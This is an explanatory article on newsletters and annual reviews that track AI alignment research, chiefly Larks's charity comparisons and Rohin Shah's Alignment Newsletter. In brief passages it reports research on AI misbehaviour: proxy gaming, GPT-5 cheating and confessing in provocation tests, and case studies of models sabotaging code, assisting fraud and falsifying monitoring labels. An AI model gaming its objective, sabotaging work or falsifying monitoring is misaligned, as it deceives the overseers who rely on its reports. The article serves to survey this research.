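# Newsletters and Annual Reviews That Track AI Alignment Research

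## Why alignment research needed regular summaries

AI alignment is the research problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. It is part of technical AI safety, the wider technical effort to prevent harm from AI systems. Since 2016, a few people have published regular summaries of alignment research for readers who could not keep up with it themselves. Four of these series together span the whole period. Larks, a pseudonymous writer, produced annual reviews for people choosing where to donate. Rohin Shah, a machine-learning researcher, started the weekly *Alignment Newsletter* in 2018, and the researcher Dan Hendrycks started the ML Safety Newsletter in 2021. Arb Research, a research consultancy, produces yearly "shallow reviews".

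Alignment is a problem because developers can seldom write down exactly what they want from a system. They instead train it on something they can measure, and a capable system may learn to score well on that measure while doing badly at the intended task. Researchers call this proxy gaming. In the ML Safety Newsletter's *MLSN 1 ICLR Safety Paper Roundup* (2021), Hendrycks summarised a paper that found proxy gaming in a traffic-control environment, a COVID response simulator, an Atari game and a simulated blood glucose controller. Larger networks could optimise the proxy further, at the expense of the real objective.

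Other alignment work tests a remedy. According to the ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2026), OpenAI researchers changed the reward-based training of the language model GPT-5. A quarter of the time, the model performed a task and then reported whether it had broken the company's safety policy. A second model judged the report, and GPT-5 earned a reward for an accurate report even if it had misbehaved. In tests meant to provoke cheating or making things up, the retrained model reported its violations much more often than the default model did.

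Definitions of the field vary, so two careful summaries of the same year can list quite different papers. LessWrong, one of the forums where the field grew up, defines alignment broadly as bringing powerful AI systems into line with human values and interests, with a threat to humanity's existence as the central concern. The same definition appears in the *AI* entry on GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to the site. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) uses "alignment" to mean steering machine-learning systems, and lists it beside three other problems: withstanding hazards, identifying them, and reducing the hazards of deployment. Arb Research counts instruction-following, value alignment and control as AI safety but leaves out security and misuse.

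### Where the work appeared

A newcomer to most sciences can start with the journals, but alignment had no journal of its own when these series began. Researchers put their papers on arXiv, a public server that takes papers before peer review, and sent some of them to machine-learning conferences, where they appeared among many papers on other subjects. Titles gave readers little help in finding alignment work. TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark of whether language models repeat common misconceptions, has neither "alignment" nor "safety" in its full title. Hendrycks filed it under monitoring, although he took its main result, that larger models repeated more misconceptions, as a sign that simple training objectives can produce misaligned models.

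The volume has since become very large. The Guardrail, a weekly digest of AI safety papers, picked ten out of 664 in one week of January 2026. Not all of the 664 were about alignment. One of the featured papers, for example, was about how a standard statistical learning method fails when synthetic data contaminates its training set. But if only a tenth of the 664 were relevant to alignment, a conscientious reader would still have had more than sixty papers to read that week.

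Much of the argument about alignment took place on three linked discussion sites. LessWrong began in 2009 as a community blog about human reasoning and came to host long debates about advanced AI. The Alignment Forum is a narrower site for technical alignment research, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, so many of its readers have donations to allocate. Most of the summaries also appeared on one or more of these sites. In LessWrong's list of the *Alignment Newsletter*, every issue has the symbol for a post shared with the Alignment Forum except #61, which was about AI policy and governance. The reason isn't listed, but the exception fits the Alignment Forum's technical focus.

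Forum readers can vote and comment on posts, which arXiv does not allow. Votes are a crude guide because they show how much one site's readers liked a post, but not why. The comments can be more useful, but they are easy to lose. Issue #80 of Shah's newsletter, on why AI risk might be solved without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future, drew 95 comments, while most issues drew few or none. Anyone looking for that discussion today would have to know that it is under a newsletter post.

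AI companies also publish on their own sites. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* had posts in each of May, June and July 2026, including four case studies of models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud, falsifying monitoring labels and coaching whistleblowers. Other companies give outsiders less information. Arb Research's third review listed OpenAI as having no public alignment agenda and pointed readers to the personal views of one employee, Boaz Barak. An agenda here means a line of work with a shared aim and an argument for why it would help. When a company does not state its agenda, a summariser has to piece it together from scattered papers.

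Between February and April 2026, Alignment Research Feed, a third-party site that gathers links from across the field, listed a wide mix of material. It included a study of emotion concepts inside a language model, a podcast episode on program equilibrium in game theory, proposals for verifying international AI agreements, an explainer on representation theorems, and the newsletter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. The feed also listed at least six issues of Import AI, Jack Clark's newsletter on AI research, so by then readers had to keep up with summaries as well as original work.

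Some relevant work was not about AI. Shah headlined issues of his newsletter with the economics of principals and agents, economic growth theory, and *Engineering a Safer World*, a book about accidents in complex systems. A machine-learning researcher would have had little reason to come across this work.

Other material never became public in a convenient form. Arb Research worked from papers and blog posts, and left out privately circulated documents, code repositories and Discord servers. Its reviewers also admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that someone can already write a paper about. Even the widest of the four series therefore covers only the published part of the field, and nobody knows how large the rest is.

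### Three jobs for a summary

In fields that have journals, the journals announce new work, have referees judge it before publication, and keep an indexed archive. Anyone summarizing alignment research had to choose which of these jobs to take on.

The simplest job is news, which means telling readers what has just appeared and leaving them to judge it. In the comments on Shah's *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), one reader said that the newsletter helped maintain "my situational awareness of the AI alignment ecosystem". News is also the job with the most substitutes. Another commenter pointed out that Google Scholar already recommends new papers on its homepage, and automated feeds have made such alerts even easier to get.

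Readers need summaries that judge whether a piece of work matters and whether to believe it. This need is greater in alignment than in most fields, because a preprint or forum post may have had no referee, and a donor or student often cannot check the argument alone. The EA Forum's entry on Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* accordingly describes it as offering "summaries and opinions". In a small field, though, the people judging the research also work at the organisations producing it. Shah was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he started and later a researcher at DeepMind, one of the laboratories whose work he summarised. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, and one of the four papers in issue #19 of the *ML Safety Newsletter* came partly from researchers there. Readers should know about these ties, though they do not make the opinions wrong, and it is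 hard to see who else could have supplied them.

The last job of regular summaries is lookup, which means helping someone find a piece of work years later. Arb Research names this among its purposes, offering help with "that thing you vaguely remember reading about". Shah kept a public spreadsheet of every summary for similar use. The searchable record that a series leaves behind, whether a spreadsheet, a set of tagged posts or a website, is its archive. Unlike news, an archive can stay useful after the author stops writing.

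Reporting new work and summarising older work compete for an author's time. A weekly deadline favours work published that week, so an important paper from three years earlier has no natural place in the issue. In the comments on the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, a reader suggested using a new source on a topic as an occasion to summarise the state of the whole topic. Shah replied that he had recently started doing this occasionally. It is a sensible compromise, though it requires far more reading than covering the new paper alone.

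A series of summaries can also fall short by favouring some subjects or by stopping. In 2022 Apart Research, an AI safety research organisation, launched its own weekly updates. Its *Newsletter for Alignment Research* argued that existing resources were either biased towards specific topics or had not been kept up to date over the previous year. The two complaints are distinct, though Apart was not a neutral judge because it was promoting a competing product. A series' coverage is the share of a period's relevant work that it lists or summarises. Its selection rule is the basis on which its author includes or omits work, which the author may state or leave readers to infer. A lapse is the end or long interruption of a series, whether or not it is announced.

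### The four series and their status

A series is a set of summaries published under one name, whether weekly, irregularly or once a year. The forums have hosted many, including paper roundups by Quintin Pope and a forecasting newsletter by Nuño Sempere, both filed under LessWrong's *Newsletters* tag. The four in the table, described as they stood in December 2026, differ in whether they summarise by organisation, paper or agenda.

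| Series | Author | First issue | Latest known issue | Frequency | Unit of summary | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment literature review and charity comparison | Larks | December 2016 | December 2021 | Annual | Organisation | Stopped |
| Alignment Newsletter | Rohin Shah, with contributors | 9 April 2018 (#1) | July 2022 (#173) | Weekly, with gaps | Paper or post | Stopped |
| ML Safety Newsletter | Dan Hendrycks, later with Alice Blair | October 2021 (#1) | 12 March 2026 (#19) | Planned as monthly, in practice irregular | Paper | Uncertain |
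| Shallow reviews of technical AI safety | Gavin Leech and others, Arb Research | November 2023 | December 2025 (third) | Annual | Agenda | Continuing |

The Alignment Newsletter has stopped publishing, though its forum pages still describe it as active. Its list of issues ends with #172, titled "Sorry for the long hiatus!", and #173, which covers language models from DeepMind. Shah's introduction on LessWrong still describes a weekly publication, and the EA Forum entry, whose count of more than 2,600 subscribers dates from May 2022, says he continues to run it.

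The ML Safety Newsletter is easy to confuse with the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, a separate publication that requires no technical background and reached its 86th issue on 24 November 2026. The Center recommends the ML Safety Newsletter to readers of the *AI Safety Newsletter* who want "highly technical safety news".

It is harder to say whether the ML Safety Newsletter is still running. Reletter, a commercial directory of newsletters, lists it as active but infrequent and shows gaps of roughly one to three months between issues #14 and #18. The date of #19 comes from Alignment Research Feed. If no issue has appeared since #19, the gap had reached nearly nine months by December 2026, about three times the longest of those earlier gaps, and would already count as a lapse under the definition above.

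## Larks's annual reviews and charity comparisons, 2016 to 2021

Larks wrote his annual reviews, the oldest of the four series, for donors. For each one, he read much of what AI safety organisations had published that year, summarised it, and compared it with their spending and cash reserves. He likened this work to that of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, and of a securities analyst, who studies companies' results and finances for investors. He had a background in institutional investment, which shows in the reviews. In 2018 he wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody else had attempted the task.

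Larks judged each organisation's research over the year and compared it with the organisation's budget to get a sense of its average cost-effectiveness. He also divided its cash and pledged grants by the next year's planned budget to find how many years it could keep going without new donations, and he treated that number as a rough measure of urgency.

Judging research is harder than dividing reserves by budget, and Larks didn't count papers or give organisations a score. In what appears to be the conclusion of the 2017 edition, he admitted to having "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science", and said he had weighed productivity against resources subjectively. He described his approach in almost the same words in 2021. Readers therefore got the research summaries and the financial accounts, but saw little of how he weighed one against the other.

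### Inside the 2021 edition

The 2021 edition, the last, covers research from 1 December 2020 to 30 November 2021. It has entries for 23 research organisations and eight funders and support groups, and its bibliography lists more than 110 works. A typical research entry first describes what the organisation does, who runs it and who has recently joined or left. It then discusses the organisation's papers, most in a paragraph each, and ends with its finances.

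The entry for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) shows how Larks reviewed a paper. Nick Bostrom founded FHI at Oxford in 2005 to study existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential). The first of the seven pieces Larks reviewed in the entry is a paper by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda on imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying a teacher. Their imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the teacher and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it.

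Suppose there are two models and two actions. One model gives the first action a probability of 70% and the other gives it 40%, so the imitator takes it 40% of the time. They give the second action 30% and 60%, so the imitator takes it 30% of the time. In the remaining 30% of cases, the imitator asks the teacher what to do. As evidence rules out bad models, the surviving ones agree more closely and the imitator asks less often.

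Larks explained that this keeps the chance of a catastrophe low if the plausible set contains the true model of the teacher at the start, though he wasn't sure that it would. He called the paper excellent but complained about its presentation. A forum post about the work made clear that it addressed mesa-optimisers, which are learned systems that pursue goals of their own, but the paper never used the term. Larks suspected that the authors had dropped it to satisfy reviewers.

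Larks was much less kind about an argument by Andrew Critch, a researcher associated with Berkeley, that competition between AI-run companies could end in human extinction even if each AI system was well aligned. Larks replied on economic grounds that competition fierce enough to force every firm to be efficient is normally good for customers, and that firms in that position couldn't afford the fortified compounds Critch's scenario required. Whether or not he was right, a donor learned more from this than from an abstract, because Larks gave reasons for his doubt that anyone could check.

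Each paragraph ends with a topic tag, such as #Interpretability or #GameTheory, so readers can search the page by subject. Larks chose the 21 tags informally, and they include both #NearTerm and #ShortTerm. He advised readers to try more than one tag.

### When the comparison worked

Larks's entry on FHI covers plenty of research but gives no budget. Oxford University had apparently barred the institute from fundraising, and FHI told Larks that it therefore couldn't share financial information. He didn't know the reason for the ban and could only guess that the budget was relatively large. Readers could learn that FHI did good work, but they couldn't judge its cost-effectiveness.

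GovAI, a centre for research on AI governance, was part of FHI until 2021, when it became independent. It told Larks that it had around $3.5m in cash and expected this to last two to three years. Larks's rule of thumb was that a charity with much more than 18 months of reserves doesn't urgently need donations, and GovAI wasn't asking for any, so a donor could conclude that a donation wasn't urgent. The entry doesn't give annual spending, so a reader who wanted to compare output with cost had to estimate the budget from the reserves, which imply about $1.2m to $1.75m a year.

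The table gives the 2021 edition's figures for these two and six others. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Ought was building a research assistant from language models, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) studies a range of large-scale threats. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) hires staff for university research groups, and AI Impacts does background research on questions such as when advanced AI will arrive.

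| Organisation | Spent in 2021 | Planned for 2022 | Cash and pledges | Reserves in years, as Larks gave them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | $1.25m | $1.75m | $11m | 6.2 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | about $7.5m | $6m | $30m | 5.2 |
| GovAI | no figure | no figure | $3.5m | 2 to 3 |
| Ought | $1.4m | $2m | $3.8m | 1.9 |
| GCRI | $415,000 | $350,000 | $600,000 | 1.7 |
| BERI | $2.3m | $2m | $2.4m | 1.2 |
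| AI Impacts | $240,000 | $650,000 | $340,000 | 0.5 |
| FHI | no figure | no figure | no figure | no figure |

Larks called these calculations "very naïve" and warned that they were only suggestive. One weakness is that they depend on each organisation's own spending plans. AI Impacts looks by far the most urgent case in the table partly because it hoped to nearly triple its spending. At its 2021 rate, the same cash would have lasted about 17 months.

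MIRI did mathematical work on the theory of agents. Its budget was public, but most of its research was not, because it kept results private by default. Larks accepted that the arguments for secrecy were strong, since some safety research could also help people build dangerous systems. But he pointed out that donors can't tell secret work from no work. If they fund anyone who asks for trust, they will attract charlatans, and if they refuse, they push researchers to publish things that would be better kept private. He had no solution to this problem, and in practice he gave MIRI little credit for work he couldn't see. He therefore hardly changed his opinion when MIRI announced in December 2020 that its secret research programme had been a disappointment.

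The comparison also included little about companies. Larks reviewed papers from OpenAI and DeepMind but thought individual donations to either would make no appreciable difference, and suggested that readers apply for jobs there instead.

These gaps matter more given where the best work came from. In the 2021 edition, Larks called five pieces excellent. One came from OpenAI, one from FHI, one from MIRI, which wasn't running a fundraiser, and one from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that makes grants and didn't need donations. The fifth, a paper on whether competition law would stop AI companies from cooperating on safety, came from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, the only one of the five organisations that could straightforwardly take a reader's money.

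A more basic problem, which better disclosure wouldn't fix, is that dividing a year's output by a year's budget shows what the average dollar bought, while a donor wants to know what the next dollar will buy. Redwood Research, a new alignment organisation in Berkeley, had recently suggested that more funding wouldn't add much to its output, so a donation would have achieved little even if its average output per dollar was very high. The reserves calculation helps only by identifying organisations that already have more money than they can soon spend.

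### Why some organisations got fuller coverage

Larks said that his coverage was uneven. If a small organisation produced a single report in the year, he could cover all of its output by reviewing that report. CHAI and its associated academics produced far more than he could read, so he reviewed a sample of the pieces that interested him most. In 2021 he wrote a paragraph on each of twelve pieces. He said this approach understated CHAI's output more than any other organisation's.

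Sampling could bias the comparison in either direction. It makes a productive centre look less productive for its budget, but because Larks chose the papers he thought were best, it makes the centre's average paper look better than it was. He also thought academic groups tend to produce some less relevant work, which is reasonable to leave out when judging their contribution to AI safety. Readers can't draw conclusions about CHAI or GCRI from the relative lengths of their entries.

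In 2020, Larks said he covered work primarily concerned with AI or with general existential risk strategy, and admitted that he judged relevance subjectively. He concentrated on papers and gave little weight to outreach, partly because papers are easier to measure and partly because he thought progress would come from persuading AI researchers. He listed papers with several authors under the first author's organisation.

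A paper's absence from the reviews is hard to interpret, because Larks may have thought it was bad or off-topic, or may not have got to it. He thought the field's growth had produced a lot of poor work, including many papers that amounted to "just use ML to learn ethics", and that peer review was bad at stopping it. He could see the case for criticising such papers in public, since he had several times met people he respected who admired work he found pointless. But he disliked conflict, so he mostly followed the usual academic convention of ignoring poor papers.

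A reader of the 2021 edition pointed out that neither it nor the previous edition mentioned infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how an agent should reason when none of its hypotheses fully describes the world. MIRI had named it among its most interesting public work of 2020. Larks replied that on reflection the work did seem to be affiliated with MIRI and perhaps should have been included, and that he might add it if he had time.

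### What changed between 2016 and 2021

On the EA Forum, Larks titled the first two editions with the following year, so the 2016 edition appears there as *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity*. In it he focused on published articles and left out blog posts, outreach and conferences. He also considered how replaceable each paper was, by asking whether AI researchers with no interest in safety would probably have written it anyway. This is a good test for donors, because there is little point in paying for research that would happen regardless.

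Larks kept the replaceability idea but dropped the restriction to articles. By 2021 the reviews covered forum posts, an edited debate between two researchers, a podcast and a short story about what it feels like to be a machine-learning algorithm. A review limited to formal papers would have missed much of the debate on the forums.

The number of organisations also grew. The contents page of the 2017 edition, *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, lists six (MIRI, FHI, GCRI, CSER, AI Impacts and CHAI) and a section for other related organisations. The following year Larks added several more groups and read more widely. By 2020 he was advising people to go straight to the parts that interested them rather than read the whole review. The 2021 edition had 31 entries, about five times as many as the 2017 edition, counting only organisations with their own entries.

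This made the reviews useful to people who had no money to give. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the first edition, *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, said it would help anyone who wanted an overview of MIRI's and FHI's papers. In 2021 Larks aimed to let someone who had ignored the field all year read the review and its linked documents and be about as well prepared to donate as possible without interviewing people.

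He also consulted the organisations more, showing draft entries to 13 of them in 2020 and to at least 22 in 2021. In 2021, for the first time, he asked each organisation he contacted which other organisation it would most like to see funded. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which pools donations and makes grants, often to individual researchers, was the clear favourite. Larks noted that some respondents might have hoped for grants from the fund, but thought this had little effect on their answers.

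### Where Larks gave his own money

Larks wanted readers to make up their own minds, so he wrote his donation decision in ROT13, a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. Readers could decode it in seconds but wouldn't read it by accident. By 2018 he was already using this method, or a similar one, to hide his conclusions.

Larks's choices changed a good deal over the years. In what appears to be his 2017 conclusion, he described MIRI as a long-shot bet on a particular view of the future, but basically irreplaceable if that view was right. He also singled out GCRI for producing so much on roughly a tenth of others' budgets. By 2020 he had lost patience with MIRI's secrecy. In the decoded text, he wrote that it had good people and a good track record, but that he couldn't back a large organisation after many years without tangible evidence. That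 year he planned to donate a significant amount to CHAI and to give to the LTFF again, and would probably give to BERI.

In 2021 Larks chose only the LTFF, with BERI as his likely second choice. He wrote that many of the organisations doing the best research were companies or already had enough money, and that others didn't disclose enough for him to evaluate them. He valued the fund's support for independent researchers and wanted it to have enough money that skilled people could count on its grants for a career. After six years of comparing organisations himself, he was leaving the allocation to someone else, and he joked in the same edition that evaluating organisations that evaluate organisations is "dramatically simpler" than evaluating organisations.

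The choice also fits poorly with his own standards. He had criticised the LTFF at length for poor disclosure. Its website listed no grant round after April although there had been two more, and its running total of payouts was about $3.5m out of date. He was satisfied by information that the fund had shared with him privately. That is a sensible reason for Larks to donate, but his readers couldn't check that information, and he usually counted the reviews' mostly public evidence as a strength.

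One commenter on the 2021 edition wanted more explicit advice, and suggested that Larks rank the organisations or at least say which were worth funding. They also asked which research organisation he would have chosen if the LTFF and BERI hadn't been options. A ranking would have been more useful to donors in a hurry, but it would also have put more weight on one person's judgement, which by 2021 came with a serious warning.

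### Conflicts of interest and the single judge

In 2020 Larks disclosed that he had been a summer fellow at MIRI years earlier and had volunteered briefly for an effective altruism group, and that his wife had done some contract work for Open Philanthropy. In 2021 he wrote that he had acquired many conflicts of interest, but that another ethical constraint stopped him from disclosing all of them individually. He told readers to assume that he could have a conflict over "any and all reviewed organisations".

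A commenter objected that a blanket warning about conflicts of interest didn't help readers assess any particular organisation, and suggested that Larks give each one a rough label, such as mild or strong. Larks agreed that this would be much more useful and said that he had essentially written it into an earlier draft. However, the constraint made it difficult to reveal even that a conflict existed with a particular group.

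It's hard to see what else Larks could have done, short of not publishing. The warning about conflicts of interest weakens some parts of the review more than others. Readers can still check a summary against the paper, and the budget figures came from the organisations. But nobody outside can tell whether a conflict affected which papers he praised, which he left out, or where he donated. Larks seems to have made the same distinction, since he began the 2021 decision by saying it was only a record of where he was donating, not a recommendation.

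Even without conflicts, the reviews depended on one person with a job and a family. Larks described himself as a non-expert and said he found pieces written in words easier to evaluate than technical ones, though he thought the technical ones were much more valuable. He generally hadn't checked the proofs in the papers, and several times he told readers that he had not followed a step. He also had strong opinions on matters besides AI, and a mild preference for funding organisations outside the San Francisco Bay Area. When a commenter suggested testing that preference against the record, Larks answered that location hardly matters once one has looked directly at an organisation's research, and that he thought he had given more to Bay Area groups than to others.

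Commenters caught some mistakes. Larks had written that TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, used the language model GPT-3 to judge whether answers were true. One of its authors clarified that people had judged all the results in the paper, which also showed that GPT-3 could be a fairly reliable substitute in some conditions. Larks also fixed an outdated line about who advised another funder, carried over from the 2020 edition, after someone from BERI corrected it. This sort of checking works well for facts about the readers themselves, but an organisation has less reason to point out that its review was too generous.

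Being an outsider probably made it easier for Larks to criticize Open Philanthropy, though. He noted that it was such a dominant funder that nearly everyone able to evaluate it had taken its money or might want to. He scanned the publications of the first two classes of its AI fellowship, which pays for doctorates, and found that over half of the fellows had published nothing relevant to AI safety from 2019 to 2021. Only two had co-written a paper that he thought highly relevant. Open Philanthropy replied that part of the fellowship's purpose was to build a community, and Larks said that he saw limited evidence of one.

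### Organisations as the unit of review

Larks defended reviewing organisations rather than people. Small donors can't easily fund individual researchers, and he worried that funders who try to pick brilliant people end up choosing good talkers and their own friends. He thought past results were harder to fake, but accepted that relying on them puts new organisations at a disadvantage. He thought these organisations should get their early money from people who know them well, as startups do before they go public.

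Larks's method left him least time to read research by people who worked alone. He put unaffiliated research near the end of his reviews, in a section where he said he had skipped a great deal, including good work on the Alignment Forum, because he gave priority to reading that would help donors choose between organisations. Yet in 2021 he gave his money to the LTFF because it supported individual safety researchers.

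A review arranged by organisation can also assume without explanation that each organisation belongs there. In 2021, one commenter couldn't see how Ought's work still related to alignment, now that it was building a research assistant. An Ought co-founder replied that breaking a large task into steps that humans can understand may be a safer way to train powerful systems than training only on the final result, and that the assistant was a test of whether this works. Larks had listed Ought as a safety organisation but had tagged the only Ought paper in the review #Capabilities.

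### Flint on depth and growth

Alex Flint responded to the series in *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review*. He admired the work, and thought that drawing conclusions from a year's research was much harder than summarising it. He agreed with Larks's decision not to rely on counts of papers. Flint wanted to fund "depth", meaning technical work that improves our understanding of how to build beneficial AI, but had no idea how to spot it quickly. He asked which research from 2012, or from 2018, had moved the field forward, and suspected that the answer was very hard to find even years later.

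Larks had to judge some papers within weeks of their publication, when it is hardest to know whether they will matter. Alignment research also has nothing like a share price, which eventually shows investors that they misjudged a company. Larks's verdicts are best read as informed first impressions.

Flint also attacked Larks's theory of how the field would succeed, which Larks called the research flywheel. In this theory, researchers identify interesting problems, which attracts people to the field. They solve some of them, which brings prestige and attracts more people, and the cycle repeats. Flint called this "completely wrong", arguing that most people find it hard to ignore noise, so a bigger field makes deep work harder by default, much as a bigger codebase or company does. He agreed that the field had to grow, but wanted it to aim for depth and accept growth as an unfortunate by-product.

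A commenter replied that the comparison with a company exaggerates the problem, because researchers can ignore each other in a way that colleagues can't. Someone at MIRI had told her he hardly read other people's work. She thought the pressure to keep publishing did more to prevent deep work in academia. Flint then narrowed his claim, saying he was happy to help anyone who wanted to work on AI safety, whatever their skill, and objected only to using prestige and similar incentives to attract people who didn't much care about the problem.

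The narrower claim seems right, and it matters for the reviews because Larks gave credit for bringing people into the field. In 2021 he praised a survey of open problems in machine-learning safety as a good introduction for mainstream researchers, while saying it probably had little new for his readers. Someone who shared Flint's view would have valued the survey less. Larks kept the flywheel in the 2021 edition and added that he hoped a growing share of AI researchers would come to care about safety and choose safer techniques voluntarily.

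Finally, Flint was struck that much of the best research came from large organisations that neither needed nor accepted more money. He was glad they had funding, but found it a little distressing that after 20 years the field had no scheme for turning large sums into a solution. A commenter on the 2020 edition similarly counted only four of 17 leading organisations that were publicly asking for donations. People from the organisations disagreed. One from CSER pointed out that academic groups are always open to donations. One from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, said it was short of money for policy research and called the idea that AI safety didn't need funding potentially dangerous. They had an interest in saying so, but the fact that an organisation isn't publicly asking for donations is weak evidence that it couldn't use them.

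### The end of the series

The 2021 edition was the last, although Larks promised to cover Anthropic's first paper the following year because it had missed the cut-off by one day. He also advertised for a research assistant to email organisations and enter data, because there was more ground to cover each year and he had less time. He wrote that he was spending more of that time collecting scattered information and less of it on analysis.

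Larks gave no sign in that edition that he planned to stop, so his remarks about time don't establish why he did. In November 2023 Gavin Leech, in *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, referred to "the late Larks reviews" and said his own review, unlike those, was not mainly meant to direct donations.

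## The Alignment Newsletter, 2018 to 2022

Rohin Shah started the *Alignment Newsletter* to save his colleagues time. He wrote for researchers almost every week, whereas Larks wrote for donors once a year. Shah was a doctoral student at CHAI when someone at a seminar suggested that everyone take turns finding new papers and sending them round. He already collected and summarised papers for his own notes, so he offered to do the job alone and to say who should read each paper.

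Rohin Shah tried the newsletter out inside CHAI for a little under two months, because he thought that one which fizzled out would make people less likely to subscribe to the next. By the fourth internal issue he knew that he couldn't summarise every link he found, so he began to send some without summaries. On 9 April 2018 he sent the first public issue to himself and one test recipient. He recalled in the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* that he wanted at that stage to list the week's relevant reading and help people decide what to open. Within a year he was writing some of the summaries so that people could skip the original.

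### How Shah made an issue

Shah found material through other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a tool for sifting new papers on arXiv. He estimated he could decide in about five minutes whether a piece belonged in the newsletter, and that reading and summarising it was most of the work. By April 2019 his sources were getting worse. Twitter kept showing him attention-grabbing posts, and Arxiv Sanity, which had supplied most of his academic papers, had more or less stopped working for him. He didn't know why, and he asked his readers for suggestions. The newsletter therefore probably omitted some papers only because he never saw them.

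Each piece Shah chose went into a spreadsheet, which he had built for his own use before the first public issue, and a script turned the new entries into an email. He asked readers to think of him as the person who maintained "a giant spreadsheet of alignment-related papers". The weekly email, he said, was only its changelog, the list of recent changes that programmers publish with software. Readers starting a literature review could go to the right category and use the summaries to choose what to read in full, and those who came across a new paper could search for its title to check whether Shah had already written about it. He also recommended the spreadsheet for tracing ideas discussed mainly on the forums, where Google Scholar was little help.

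Shah searched it a couple of times a week, often to remind himself what he had thought of something he'd read long before. He admitted that it probably suited him better than anyone else, because he had invented the categories and read far more than the typical researcher.

Each entry summarised a work's argument or results, then gave an opinion in a separate paragraph under the summariser's name. Shah considered these opinions probably the most important feature of the newsletter. He argued that many authors write to impress and that even honest ones write about ideas they already think are important, so readers benefit from the view of a researcher who didn't do the work. He saw that nobody was left to give a fresh view of his own posts, and he had no easy solution.

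Shah had decided at the outset not to criticise any piece of research strongly in the public newsletter. He estimated that, nine times out of ten, talking to the authors would improve his view of work he had disliked. He also didn't want to alienate people, or to have a large part of the field adopt his objections. He sent his strong criticisms to CHAI colleagues in a private edition, and the script removed them from the public one. A subscriber who read a lukewarm opinion therefore couldn't tell whether Shah was mildly positive or had cut his main objection. Shah accepted that the policy made him more likely to give wrong impressions, but argued that researchers could debate the work elsewhere, such as on the Alignment Forum or in person.

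Issue #94 has eight summaries and one link without a summary, arranged under highlights, alignment topics and other progress in AI. Shah began with a forum post by John Wentworth, who argued that the central problem of alignment is translation between human concepts and the possibly very alien concepts of an AI system. Shah liked the idea but doubted that translation was the central problem. He wrote that if bad translation were the main danger, he would prefer to solve it with an undo button or off switch, but that such devices fail because the AI is optimising for something.

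Zach, a contributor, wrote one of the other summaries, on a method for learning from demonstrations. He found the results promising but noted that the researchers hadn't done an ablation, which is a test that removes one part of a method to see whether it matters. Shah disclosed a personal connection to two of the items. He had co-written a paper that he compared with a post on game theory, and he had been interviewed for a post about optimistic researchers.

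### One item in detail

Issue #173 includes a good example of a long summary. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues had asked how developers should divide a fixed amount of computation between making a language model larger and training it on more text. Shah began with their answer, that developers had been making their models too big and training them on too little text. Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of the parameters of the earlier Gopher, on four times as much data. Chinchilla used the same amount of training computation as Gopher and did better on a wide variety of measures.

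At that point Shah told readers that they could skip to his opinion, then explained the method. The computation C is proportional to the number of parameters N times the amount of data D. If the best N for a given C grows as C to the power a, and the best D as C to the power b, then a and b must add up to 1, because N times D has to grow exactly as fast as C. The question is then how much of that 1 goes to model size and how much to data.

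The researchers estimated the split in three ways, and Shah described the one he liked best. They trained models of many sizes and recorded each one's final loss, a measure of its prediction error. For each amount of computation, they fitted a parabola to the losses and took its lowest point as the best size. They then fitted a curve through the best sizes for different amounts of computation. This gave 0.49 for a, and the other two methods gave 0.5 and 0.46.

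Shah rounded a to 0.5 and calculated that a developer with ten times the computation should train a model 3.2 times as large on 3.2 times as much data. An influential earlier estimate of 0.74 implies a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data.

In his opinion on the paper, Shah considered what the result meant for predictions of when very powerful AI will arrive. Anyone who extrapolates from past progress should expect it sooner, because developers can now get better models from the same computation. The effect is less clear for a method called biological anchors, which estimates the computation such a system would need from biological quantities such as those of the brain. Training a model of a given size now takes more computation than people had thought, which pushes the predicted date back. A smaller model might now be enough, but Shah saw no obvious reason to assume so.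 Few readers would have worked out from the paper that the result could move the two forecasts in opposite directions, which is a good argument for his separate opinions.

### Hours and readers

In April 2019 Shah estimated that each issue took him about 15 hours, or 15 to 20 hours including the work of two contributors. He put his own total for the first year at 700 to 800 hours, about half of which he would have spent reading and summarising papers anyway. The newsletter therefore added 300 to 400 hours of work, about as much as he had spent on two of his research projects combined, including the resulting papers, posts and talks.

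The newsletter was also adding more to his workload, although the hours per issue stayed about the same. At first he wanted to read a lot of papers for his own benefit, so the newsletter added only four or five hours a week. A year later he was less keen to read so widely, and it added eight to ten.

Shah published readership figures in both of his retrospectives, the second in April 2021. The last row of the table shows his subscriber numbers multiplied by his click-through rates, which assumes the rates are shares of all subscribers.

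| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Open rate | just over 50% | about 39% |
| Click-through rate | 10 to 15% | about 4% |
| People opening an issue | about 450 | about 950 |
| People clicking a link | about 90 to 130 | about 100 |

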